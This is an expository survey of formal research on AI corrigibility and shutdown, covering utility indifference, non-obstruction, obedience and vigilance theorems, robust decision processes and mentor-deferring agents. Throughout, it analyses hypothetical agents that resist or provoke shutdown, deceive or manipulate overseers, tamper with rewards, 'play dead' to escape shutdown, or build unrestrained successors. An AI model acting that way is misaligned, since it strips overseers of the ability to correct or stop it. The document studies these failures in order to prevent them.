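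Now suppose the humans leave the agent alone unless something alarms them. The agent earns at most 3 if they leave it alone and at least 6 if they correct it, so its best policy is to alarm them. Turner's argument applies beyond this example, because a reward on end states ranks those states the same way in every environment. If the ranking puts every corrected state above every uncorrected one, the agent accepts corrections that would happen anyway and also provokes corrections that otherwise wouldn't happen.

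A tie avoids both problems in this small model. If every corrected state is worth exactly 3, the agent loses nothing by accepting any correction, gains nothing by provoking one, and heads for A if the humans leave it alone. But this depends on 3 being the most it can get uncorrected. If something blocks the way to A, that maximum falls to 2, and the agent again gains by provoking a correction. If a new state worth 4 becomes reachable, it gains by disabling correction. For each environment, some value for the corrected states produces the tie, but no single value does so in all of them.

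Soares and colleagues had found the same difficulty with a shutdown button. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets its normal utility if they don't press the button, and utility c for shutting down if they do. Soares and colleagues prove that if c is too low, the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If c is too high, it will give up some utility to make a press more likely. They point out that it might then do harm on purpose to get the programmers to press the button.

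Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. By giving up a little of its normal utility, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The payments that prevent both kinds of manipulation depend on what manipulation costs:

| Cost of manipulating | Agent prevents a press if c is | Agent provokes a press if c is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 7.75 | above 10.25 |
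| 0.1 | below 9.775 | above 10.025 |
| 0.01 | below 9.9775 | above 10.0025 |

For each cost, a range of payments works, but only c = 10 works for every positive cost, however small. Soares and colleagues choose c = 10 because it is the most the agent could earn if nobody pressed the button. That maximum depends on the task, so they turn to *utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong's technique for adjusting the payment to whatever the agent would otherwise expect to earn. The technique is a response function from situations to payments.

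Turner discusses another reward that changes with the environment, *attainable utility preservation*. It penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the off switch keeps abilities it would have lost, so it receives a large penalty. If doing nothing leads to a correction towards C, the agent is penalised for avoiding that correction instead. Turner found that this can make an agent accept shutdown without seeking it, but only in a narrow range of situations, and does not consider it a solution.

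### One AI policy for many human goals

Accepting correction is valuable because people may be wrong about what they want, or may change their minds. Turner therefore proposed judging an AI system by how it affects people's ability to pursue different goals. An AI satisfies *non-obstruction* if, for every goal in a stated set, switching the AI on leaves people no worse off.

To state this exactly, let P be a goal, expressed as a payoff for each possible outcome, and let pol(P) be the policy the human would follow with that goal. Let V(P, on) be the payoff the human can expect from pol(P) if the AI is on, and V(P, off) the payoff if it is off. The AI is non-obstructive for a set S of goals if

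for every P in S, V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off).

A system with this property satisfies an exists-for-all claim because the AI's policy is the same throughout. This may seem impossible when S contains conflicting goals. In Turner's example, a human who leaves the AI off can choose between doughnuts and dogs. If the human switches it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, doughnuts and dogs. The first three rows of the table show the AI's possible choices for humans who care about only one of the outcomes. The last row shows a modified game in which the AI first asks the human what to deliver.

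| AI's fixed policy | Human wants pancakes | Human wants doughnuts | Human wants dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pancakes | better off | worse off | worse off |
| Always doughnuts | no change | no change | worse off |
| Always dogs | no change | worse off | no change |
| Whatever the human asks for | better off | no change | no change |

The policy in the last row works for every goal because the human's request depends on the goal, so the human supplies the response function and the AI doesn't need its own. Turner suggests that an AI could even avoid obstructing either a goal or its exact opposite by handing over a large sum of money and shutting down.

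No AI can be non-obstructive for every conceivable goal. For example, every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI. Designers may also want to leave some goals out of S. An AI that accepts correction from everyone except people who want to maximise torture is still corrigible for most purposes. A claim of non-obstruction therefore means little until somebody specifies S.

An AI can also be non-obstructive without being corrigible, or the reverse. An AI that hides, returns the energy it used and never bothers anyone obstructs almost nobody, although nobody can correct it. An AI that wouldn't resist correction might still do damage too quickly for humans to correct it in time.

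One published objection to non-obstruction is that it gives every goal in S a veto. Suppose people don't yet know whether they want P or Q, and are following a plan that is ideal for Q but achieves only 40% as much for P. An AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for Q and far better for P. Non-obstruction might prevent the AI from mentioning this plan, because people would lose 1% if their goal turned out to be Q. The same critic also worried that if pol(P) overstates how well people plan, an AI can satisfy the definition and still leave real people in a position where one mistake is disastrous.

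Turner replied that non-obstruction is meant to explain what corrigibility is good for, and was never meant as a rule for how an AI should choose its actions. Turner also argued that people's plans are reasonable for the goals that matter, and that even a corrigible AI cannot rescue people whose plans are hopeless. For the veto, Turner suggested a margin, which the critic agreed would deal with the likely cases. The requirement could be that, for every goal in S, people with the AI on can achieve at least 98% of what they could have achieved without it. The AI could then mention the plan that reduces what people can achieve for Q by only 1%. A margin keeps the exists-for-all form but makes the requirement on each goal easier to meet.

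### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned these ideas into theorems about shutdown. In their model, an agent acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. The system, including any other agents it has built, then either shuts down or continues. The human's utility is set so that zero is a neutral result. They define three conditions:

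- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1, even when the request comes in a situation where this human would not normally make it.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down, given the agent's actual policy and what the human can observe.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

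Vigilance is a property of the human, but the agent has to ensure it, for instance by not deceiving the human about its plans. Caution is needed because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that a sensible human would never ask it to stop.

A policy that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. The proof has two cases. When continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero.

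Their running example is a chatbot. With probability one half, further conversation benefits the user and is worth +1. Otherwise it is worth −1. Shutting down is worth 0. The user asks the chatbot to continue in the first case and to stop in the second, unless the chatbot manipulates them into asking for the opposite.

A "respect-obey" policy avoids manipulation and does what the user asks. A "manipulate-invert" policy manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The manipulation reverses the user's request and the inversion reverses it back, so both policies continue exactly when continuing benefits the user.

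Suppose the user now cares only about being obeyed, and gets +1 if obeyed and −1 if not. The manipulate-invert policy always disobeys.

| Policy | Expected utility with the original goal | Expected utility if the user wants only to be obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | 1/2 | 1 |
| Manipulate-invert | 1/2 | −1 |
| Shut down regardless of the request | 0 | 0 |

Measuring benefit under the user's original goal cannot distinguish the first two policies. Only the respect-obey policy still does better than shutdown after the goal changes, so Carey and Everitt argue that shutting down at the right times is not enough to keep a human in control.

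Their central theorem connects this to Turner's idea. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every *vigilance-preserving* change in the human's goal and behaviour. A change preserves vigilance if a human who was vigilant before it is still vigilant afterwards.

This restriction excludes some of the changes for which people want corrigibility. Suppose a chatbot sells users' private messages and conceals it. The present user wouldn't mind, so they have no reason to request shutdown and count as vigilant. If the user came to value privacy, shutdown would be better than continuing, but a user who doesn't know about the sales wouldn't request it. That change doesn't preserve vigilance, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The set of changes the theorem covers also depends on the agent's policy, so "every change" can include fewer cases for a secretive agent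 than for an open one.

Carey and Everitt also use a different baseline from Turner. They compare letting the AI continue with shutting it down after its first action, while Turner compares switching it on with never having used it. An agent that has made itself indispensable can pass Carey and Everitt's test because shutting it down would now be so damaging. It may still fail Turner's test, which is one reason for adding caution.

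The conditions require certainty because the proof chooses the human's new goal after the agent's policy is fixed, as Abelard does in the exists-for-all game. Suppose an agent ignores one shutdown request in a million. The proof can choose a goal under which that lapse causes a loss of 10 million, making the expected loss 10, or choose one with a larger loss if necessary. If one bound limited the loss from a lapse under every goal in the set, a small enough failure rate would do little harm.

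Their examples also include two humans whom the same manipulation affects differently. An agent that uses *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for learning what a human wants and pursuing it, may manipulate the human and then correct for the distortion it expects. This yields more utility than following unmanipulated instructions if the agent has guessed correctly which human it faces, but a wrong guess leaves the human worse off than a shutdown would. For each human, some manipulative policy yields more utility than honest obedience, but honest obedience has an expected utility of 2/3 with either human, which makes it safer for an agent that may be mistaken about people.

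The evidence for all this is proofs and worked examples. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), includes the same work, and Carey notes that it contains no experiments on AI systems.

### Whether one penalty works for every shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt also ask when indifference methods produce agents that meet the three conditions. The better of the two they study is *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It scores a policy in two imagined cases, one in which somebody makes sure that there is no shutdown request and one in which somebody makes sure that there is. With a penalty k for failing to shut down, the score is

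(expected task reward if there is no request) − k × (probability of failing to shut down if there is a request).

The agent's actions cannot change how much each case counts, so it gains nothing by influencing the shutdown request. But it has an incentive to stay able to shut down, which utility indifference does not provide, so it avoids building other agents that would ignore the request.

The theorem applies to any shutdown problem that satisfies certain assumptions, and its conclusion is that "for some k" the method produces a policy with all three properties. This is a for-all-exists claim, because k may depend on the problem.

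No single k works for all of them. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut that earns 10 extra units of reward but damages its off switch, which then fails one time in 100. The expected penalty is k/100, so the agent avoids the shortcut only if k is above 1,000. If the damaged switch would fail only one time in a million, k must be above 10 million. Any penalty a designer fixes in advance is too small for some shutdown problem.

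Bounds on the problems make one penalty possible. Suppose that task rewards always lie between −10 and 10, and that any policy that ever fails to shut down does so with a probability of at least 1%. With k above 2,000, a disobedient policy scores less than 10 − 20 = −10, while an obedient one scores at least −10. The same k then makes obedience optimal in every problem within those bounds that has an obedient policy. (The other two conditions, vigilance and caution, still have to hold at that k.)

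The second bound is hard to defend in practice because designers cannot easily rule out very rare failures. Choosing a very large k does not solve the problem, because the theorem assumes that some policy shuts down with certainty, and no physical switch is perfect. If every policy has some chance of failing, a very large k could make an agent give up nearly all useful work for a slightly more reliable switch.

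The assumption about vigilance is even more doubtful. It requires that an agent with no incentive to influence the shutdown request will leave the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt give a counterexample in which manipulating the human earns a reward for an unrelated reason. Under both indifference methods, the agent chooses to manipulate, and the human's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutdown.

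Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that does not need k. It maximises the task reward over only those policies that are obedient, cautious and sure to keep the human vigilant, and it works for every shutdown problem in which such a policy exists. But checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that could build an agent to maximise it instead. They acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits and penalising irreversible actions.

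### An impossibility result and two constructions

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents an impossibility result and a guarantee. The first concerns agents that maximise the sum of a single reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Their environments offer a shutdown action, after which all rewards are zero, and a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine reward. The environments also contain catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly scores as positive. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy the five formal versions of the shutdown criteria across this class of environments.

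The conclusion rules out a single reward function that works in every environment, but leaves open whether each environment has its own that works there. Suppose each step counts for 90% of the one before, and tampering yields 100 per step from the next step onwards, for a total worth of 900. If the tampering step itself still earns its ordinary reward, a penalty of 1,000 on that step deters the agent. But tampering that yields 200 per step is worth 1,800, which exceeds the penalty. A large enough penalty can deter any given tampering payoff, but no single penalty deters them all. The result therefore depends on the environment's payoff being set after the designer chooses the reward function.

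Nayebi's guarantee uses a score that rewards the agent for five things, in order of decreasing weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. In a one-round game, the agent can act at once, wait for the human's answer, or turn itself off. If the weights are far enough apart, *every* optimal policy waits, keeps the switch working, and tells the truth. This resembles Turner's strict corrigibility because no optimal policy prevents the correction.

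The agent gets the same reward for waiting whether the human then approves the action or switches the agent off. Unlike a bonus for being corrected, this reward therefore doesn't give the agent an incentive to provoke shutdown. The agent may still prefer one answer because of its task. It cannot lie to get that answer, but it may choose the most persuasive of the true messages that have the least impact.

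The order of the quantifiers lets a designer fix the weights without knowing which task the agent will get or how the human will respond. For every bound B, there are weights that work for every task whose utility lies between −B and B. The weights also depend on the smallest impact penalty the agent can incur. For B = 10 and a smallest penalty of 0.1, the weights 340, 230, 220, 210 and 1 are far enough apart.

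The same weights can fail if the bound is wrong. Suppose the action is worth 1,000, refusing it is worth −1,000, and the human is about to refuse by mistake. Waiting scores 340 + 220 − 1,000 = −440. Acting at once scores at least −340 − 230 + 220 − 210 + 1,000 = 440, so the agent acts without approval.

The five parts don't by themselves overcome the impossibility result, because their weighted sum is also a single reward. The one-round guarantee holds because the game contains no action that rewrites the reward. The guarantee covers a narrower class of environments than the impossibility result, so the two are compatible.

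Nayebi extends the guarantee to several rounds and to agents that build copies of themselves, which inherit the five-part score. This version requires each safety margin between the weights to exceed the most that later rounds could contribute. The third margin is at most the weight on low impact, while the total that later rounds can contribute grows with all the weights, at least four of which are as large as that one. All the margins can therefore be large enough only if the discount factor is below one-ninth, meaning that each round counts for less than one-ninth as much as the round before. This is very restrictive, since agents that plan over long periods typically use factors above 0.9. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight cannot satisfy the condition once the factor reaches one half, and suggests capping the rewards.

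The *Corrigibility Transformation*, which Rubi Hudson proposed in 2025, takes any goal that can be made corrigible and constructs a corrigible version, meaning one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid proper updates to its goal. The agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent an update without penalty. If it accepts the update, that prediction determines its reward. As in utility indifference, this reward varies with the situation, whereas a fixed reward would be too high in some environments and too low in others.

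The transformation may produce a different corrigible goal for each original goal. This is harmless because the developer knows the original goal when applying the transformation. However, the developer does not know which updates will be needed later, so each corrigible goal has to accept every proper update. The guarantee therefore also depends on a definition of "proper" that covers the corrections people will turn out to want.

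## Safe policies: one for each environment or one for all

Correction helps only if the mistake can be undone. Some actions have permanent effects, and researchers call a situation that an agent can enter but never leave a *trap*. An agent that must never enter a trap needs one policy that is safe in every environment it might be in.

Suppose an agent has to cool an overheating tank by opening one of two valves. It may wait, but it has to cool the tank eventually. The builders wired the plant in one of two ways and kept no record of which.

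| | Wiring 1 | Wiring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Open valve A** | tank cools | tank bursts |
| **Open valve B** | tank bursts | tank cools |

Each wiring has a safe policy, but no policy is safe under both. If the agent chooses by coin toss, it has an even chance of choosing safely, as the guard did at the two gates. All the risk is in the first choice, because an agent that survives it knows the wiring and can cool the tank safely from then on.

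Trial and error cannot remove that risk. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with proven performance essentially rely on trying every behaviour. In a plant like this one, half of those behaviours burst the tank.

### What an observation, a test or a mentor changes

A lamp that shows green under wiring 1 and red under wiring 2 solves the problem. "Open A if green, B if red" is a single policy that is safe under both wirings, because the policy now includes the rule for responding to the lamp.

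Now suppose the lamp is right only 90% of the time, independently at each reading. An agent that follows one reading survives with probability 0.9 under either wiring. If it keeps reading until one colour is five ahead, the chance of a fatal choice drops to 1 in 59,050. Requiring a longer lead can make the risk arbitrarily small, but never zero, because any finite run of readings can occur under both wirings, so whichever valve the agent opens could be the wrong one.

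*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) names these two levels of success. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the multiple-environment version, one strategy has to work in several such processes, and the agent doesn't know which one it faces. The agent can achieve a goal *limit-surely* if, for every ε > 0, some strategy succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε in every environment. It can achieve the goal *almost surely* if a single strategy succeeds with probability 1 in every environment. With the unreliable lamp, the agent can cool the tank limit-surely but not almost surely.

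A harmless test can let the agent learn with certainty which environment it is in. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) uses "revealing" transitions, events that are possible in one environment and impossible in another. Suppose the agent can loosen a drain screw, and steam escapes 30% of the time under wiring 1 but never under wiring 2. If steam escapes, the wiring must be 1. Twenty tests without steam would happen under wiring 1 only about 0.08% of the time, but they still don't prove that the wiring is 2. If wiring 2 has its own revealing event, such as water escaping 30% of the time, the agent can repeat the test until it sees steam or water. It then chooses the right valve with probability 1 under both wirings.

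Deciding whether a safe strategy exists becomes hard as the number of environments grows. According to *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024), the problem is PSPACE-hard for almost-sure safety, so the time it takes probably grows exponentially. Fast algorithms exist for a single known environment. Multiple environments are harder partly because the agent has to track which ones it has ruled out, and 20 environments allow over a million combinations.

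The agent could also ask a mentor who knows the plant. The policy "ask, then open the valve the mentor names" is safe under both wirings, because the mentor supplies the response function. An agent that must ask every time saves little work, so it matters whether the agent can gradually stop asking.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) models this by setting the payoff at each step to the probability of avoiding catastrophe then. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. That chance should approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that collect rewards in a world with irreversible changes, provided they can transfer what they learn between similar states.

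With such guarantees, the developer needs to know about the mentor instead of the environment. Before deployment, the developer has to know that the mentor's policy is acceptable, because the agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor. The result of Plaut and colleagues also requires a reliable measure of similarity. A measure that treated two tanks as similar because they look alike would be unreliable if their wiring differed.

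### Programs that would have to see the future

An agent can also fail because it doesn't know what will happen next, even if it knows all the rules. Computer scientists met this problem in *program synthesis*, the automatic construction of a program from a specification of what it should do. The problem arose with reactive programs, which read an input and produce an output at every step, without end.

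A specification is *satisfiable* if at least one sequence of inputs and outputs meets it. A stronger, for-all-exists condition is that every input sequence has an acceptable output sequence. The specification is *realizable* if one program produces acceptable outputs for every input sequence, using only the inputs it has received so far to choose each output.

| Specification | Some sequence meets it | Every input sequence has an acceptable output sequence | One program always succeeds |
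|---|---|---|---|
| The output is both on and off | no | no | no |
| Grant every request, but only while an outside signal permits it | yes | no | no |
| Today's output equals tomorrow's input | yes | yes | no |
| Today's output equals yesterday's input | yes | yes | yes |

The second row is based on an example in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019). If a request arrives and the signal never permits access, every output breaks the specification.

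The third row is the most important. It requires each day's output to match the next day's input. Anyone who knows the whole input sequence in advance can write down the right outputs, but a program cannot guarantee them, because whatever it outputs today, tomorrow's input may be the opposite. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, describes such specifications as requiring "clairvoyance". In symbols, someone who knows all the inputs needs only ∀x₁ ∀x₂ ... ∃y₁ ∃y₂ ..., while the program has to win the game ∀x₁ ∃y₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₂ ..., in which each output comes before the next input.

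Pnueli recounts that early synthesis work, around 1981, treated satisfiable specifications as realizable. The resulting programs worked only when the environment fully cooperated. In 1988 Roni Rosner argued that a program should meet its specification in every possible environment, including a hostile one.

This is the requirement that matters for a deployed AI system, and it takes a lot of computation. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016) gives the difficulty of checking realizability as doubly exponential for specifications in linear temporal logic, a standard language for properties that unfold over time. At n = 10, 2 to the power 2ⁿ already has 309 digits. Pnueli notes an exception for specifications that require only that some condition always holds, for which a controller can be computed in time proportional to the size of the model.

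Abadi, Lamport and Wolper (1989), in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, call a specification *weakly realizable* if, for every deterministic environment, the system has at least one acceptable run in it. This is a for-all-exists condition, but they prove that it is equivalent to realizability for all *Borel* specifications, which include practically everything people write in temporal logic. For these specifications, if the system could succeed in every deterministic environment by knowing it in advance, then one strategy succeeds in all of them without that knowledge.

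The equivalence holds because these environments can react to the system. One of them always makes tomorrow's input the opposite of today's output. No system can correctly predict tomorrow's input in that environment, even if its designer knows the rule, so the specification in the third row isn't weakly realizable either. A list of fixed input sequences doesn't include such environments.

The proof treats the specification as an infinite game in which both players see every move, and uses Donald Martin's theorem that in every Borel game, one of the players has a winning strategy. The known exceptions to the equivalence rely on the axiom of choice, and Abadi and colleagues find them artificial. The proof doesn't apply to the agent with the two valves, because the environment's first move is to choose the wiring, and the agent doesn't see it.

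### Robust decision processes

Engineers often know the probabilities in a decision process only roughly. A *robust* Markov decision process therefore has a set U of possible transition probabilities instead of a single P. If V(π, P) is the expected reward of policy π when P is true, the two orders are

max over π of (min over P in U of V(π, P)) and min over P in U of (max over π of V(π, P)).

A developer who has to fix the policy before learning P can guarantee the value on the left. The value on the right assumes that the developer learns P first. For the valves, with a reward of 1 for a cooled tank and 0 for a burst one, the values depend on what each side may do:

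| Choices allowed | Policy first | Environment first |
|---|---|---|
| Two wirings, no coin tosses | 0 | 1 |
| Two wirings, the agent may toss a coin | 1/2 | 1 |
| The agent and the environment may both randomise | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The environment decides separately for each valve whether it is fatal | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the values agree by the minimax theorem. In the fourth, they agree because the environment can now make both valves fatal, so no policy helps in either quantifier order.

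The fourth row illustrates a general rule. With finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, the two values are equal if the environment chooses the probabilities independently for each state and action, from a closed set. U is then called *rectangular*. At each state, the agent takes the action whose worst case is best. Because the choices are independent, one P can be the worst case for every action at once, and no other policy does better against that P than this one. If the choices are independent only between states, the values are still equal when each state's set of probabilities is closed and convex and the agent may randomise.

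Independence can make the model far too pessimistic. Suppose the agent has to cool ten tanks one after another, and all ten have the same wiring. It can toss a coin once and use the same valve throughout, which saves all ten tanks with probability 1/2. If the model allows each tank's wiring to vary independently, the best guaranteed probability of saving all ten is 1/1,024. A rectangular model discards the link between the tanks that makes experience useful.

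An agent needs memory to use that link. One that tosses a new coin at every tank saves all ten with probability 1/1,024, even if all ten are wired the same way. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* gives cases in which a randomised strategy beats every deterministic one in both environments, and others in which a strategy with unlimited memory beats every strategy with finite memory.

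### Planning from an approximate model

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) calculate how accurate a model has to be for an agent that makes decisions for a whole society, such as setting tax rates. The agent's goal is social welfare, an average of citizens' utilities summed over time, with later steps counting for less. A policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, from any given state, it achieves welfare within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

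Their theorem covers every society in which citizens' preferences are stable and their utilities bounded. For any tolerances ε and δ, such a policy exists if there is a world model whose worst error, over all states and actions, is below

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²).

Here γ is the discount factor, ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible welfare, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's predicted probabilities from the true ones.

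As stated, this is a for-all-exists claim, because the policy may depend on the society. The proof establishes the stronger claim that one planning procedure works in every environment where the model's error is within a given bound. It constructs an agent that uses the model to simulate future states, asks a sample of citizens to rate them, and takes the action with the highest estimated welfare. The procedure can stay the same across these environments because the construction uses the true probabilities only through the error bound.

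That neighbourhood is very small. If γ is 0.9 and ε is a tenth of ΔW, the worst error must be below about 0.000000125. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the model has to predict between 49.975% and 50.025%. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite, so the theorem does not apply when a trap is missing from the model.

Before deployment, the developer would need an error bound for every state, including states the society has never been in. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that nobody can measure the error exactly without knowing the true probabilities, and suggest a conservative estimate. They also doubt that such policies could be the main tool for social decisions.

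Their more practical proposal is a filter for any black-box agent, such as one based on a language model. They call a state *destructive* if no policy could achieve a chosen level of welfare ω from there. The filter allows an action only if its estimated value clears a threshold that includes a margin for the model's error. With high probability, every allowed action leads to states from which the best available policies would achieve at least ω on average.

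This safety condition has the form "for every state, there is a policy", since a different policy may be best in each state and the agent need not follow any of them. The filter keeps society out of traps but allows bad government.

The margin grows with the model's error until the filter blocks every action. Suppose γ is 0.9, utilities run from 0 to 1 and ω is half the maximum welfare. Even with unlimited computation, no action passes if the model's worst error is larger than the error of predicting about 52% for an event with a true probability of 50%. If the model considered both wirings of the plant equally likely, the filter would reject both valves. The agent then stops, which the definition counts as safe, although a government that stops making decisions can also do harm.

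### Shutdown in a slightly different environment

Developers test an agent in one environment and deploy it in another. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies how much the environment can change before a safe agent stops being safe. It defines a safe agent as one that eventually enters a shutdown state it cannot leave.

Their first theorem concerns agents that nearly maximise a known reward. Suppose that in environment M, every policy within ε of optimal shuts down after at most N steps on average. Then there is a tolerance δ such that in every environment M′ less than δ from M, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down after at most N + 1 steps on average. The distance between environments combines differences in rewards with differences in what happens next. The theorem also requires that in M′, no other state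 lies within √δ of a shutdown state.

The quantifier order is "for every M there is a δ such that for every M′ ...". This is a strong guarantee because, once M is fixed, one tolerance δ covers all the nearby environments and all the near-optimal policies. But the tolerance depends on M, just as δ depends on the point in ordinary continuity. If shutting down beats staying on by only a small margin in M, a small change in rewards can reverse the preference. Across all safe environments that margin can be arbitrarily small, so no single positive tolerance works for all of them. Gunter and colleagues warn that the tolerance may be too small to be of practical use.

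The condition on M′ rules out "playing dead". Gunter and colleagues construct environments arbitrarily close to M that contain a near-copy of the shutdown state, which the agent has a small probability of escaping at each step. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the agent stays inactive for an average of 1,000 steps and then resumes its activities. Nearly optimal policies in these environments go to the copy and never shut down.

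To apply the theorem, a developer has to know the reward the agent pursues, the distance between the two environments, and that the deployment environment contains no such near-copy. The last requirement is a problem because the developer knows less about the deployment environment than about the other one.

The second theorem covers a fixed policy, such as a language model that reads slightly different inputs after release. For each environment there is a limit on the size of the change, below which the probability of eventual shutdown falls by less than B times that size. With one shutdown state,

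B = (1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)),

where λ measures how slowly the agent approaches shutdown. If it has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, λ is 0.9 and B is 110. If the chance is 1%, B is 10,100. Provided it is below the limit in both environments, a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability of shutdown by at most 1.1 percentage points in the first case. In the second, the bound exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing.

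Applying this theorem requires knowing how sharply the policy responds to small changes in its input, and how far the inputs and their consequences will move. Gunter and colleagues point out that a more capable model distinguishes test inputs from real ones more clearly, which increases the measured distance. The guarantee therefore tends to be weaker for more capable models, where it is most needed.

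Their definition of safety is also weak. An agent that has a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step, whatever it does, will eventually shut down, but it can do a lot of damage first.

### One agent that defers to mentors

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, come closer to an exists-for-all result. They define a single agent for all environments that a computer program can simulate, as long as the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent's beliefs allow for a much worse reward, −L, that never actually occurs. It acts as follows:

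1. It estimates its future reward by averaging over all these environments, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions.
2. If the estimate is −1 or lower, a mentor acts in its place.
3. At random times, which become rarer, a mentor takes over for a while so that the agent can learn from the results.
4. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

The large negative reward makes the agent wary of anything new. Let E be an event that has not yet happened, such as the opening of valve A. The agent cannot rule out that E leads to a reward of −L from then on. If it gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000, its estimate after E is at most 1 − (L + 1)/1,000, which is −1 or lower once L reaches 1,999. The agent would therefore be strongly averse to any action that triggers E.

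This suspicion is stronger for simple events than for complicated ones. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that, for every event E, if L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C), the agent never triggers E before a mentor has. With a large enough L, the agent won't open either valve until a mentor has opened that valve, so if the mentor only ever opens the right one, the agent never opens the other.

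Because L depends on E, no single L covers every event, just as no single penalty k works for every shutdown problem. But one L covers all events up to a certain complexity without anyone having to list them. This is the method's main attraction, since designers cannot list every possible catastrophe. Each additional bit of complexity doubles the required L, so 100 more bits require an L about 10³⁰ times as large. An event such as "somebody comes to harm" may need a very long program to describe it, and perhaps nobody could write one.

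A higher L also makes the agent more cautious. The agent cannot distinguish good novelties from bad ones, and Ebtekar and Cohen concede that it may be unable to do anything that requires more skill than its mentors have.

The performance guarantee holds in every environment of the class, but no single bound on learning time covers them all. The agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. The expected number of steps on which it defers for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w), where w is the weight the agent assigns to the true environment. For L = 1,000 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 6.9 million steps if the environment has a 1,000-bit description, and a thousand times that if the description is a million bits long. The bound excludes planned exploration. With the theorem's exploration schedule and the same γ, mentors still take about 19% of the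 steps around the millionth step.

The developer needs to know that the rewards stay within the stated range and that the mentors never trigger the catastrophe, but not which environment the agent will face. The second requirement is stricter than it sounds, because the mentors must be able to avoid the catastrophe from every situation in which the agent might leave them. A driver who is safe from the start of a journey may still be unable to prevent a crash if handed the wheel in the middle of a skid.

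The agent also cannot be computed exactly, so any real version would be an approximation without the proved guarantee. It might also build a successor without its restraints, and a mentor who later takes over may be unable to stop that successor.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers write down their assumptions about the world and prove safety relative to them. The framework has three parts: a *world model* that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

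The world model may return a set of possibilities for each state and action, rather than one prediction. This is useful for modelling people, whose behaviour nobody can predict precisely. The verifier then has to check the policy against every behaviour in the set. This is an exists-for-all guarantee, because the same policy must be safe for every behaviour, but it covers only the behaviours the model includes.

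If the model of the plant includes only wiring 1, the verifier will correctly prove that opening valve A is safe in the model, but the real tank may still burst. If the model includes both wirings, the verifier will find that neither valve is safe to open blindly. This second result is more useful because it shows that the engineers need to install a lamp.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. Somebody has to know before deployment that the model meets this requirement, and the verifier cannot establish it because its proof takes the model as given.

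They rank world models from level 0, which is no explicit model, to level 5, at which the specification must hold in all possible worlds. Level 5 would remove the need to know anything about the environment. But they note that without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove that the system never sends the command to open valve A, but not that the tank never bursts.

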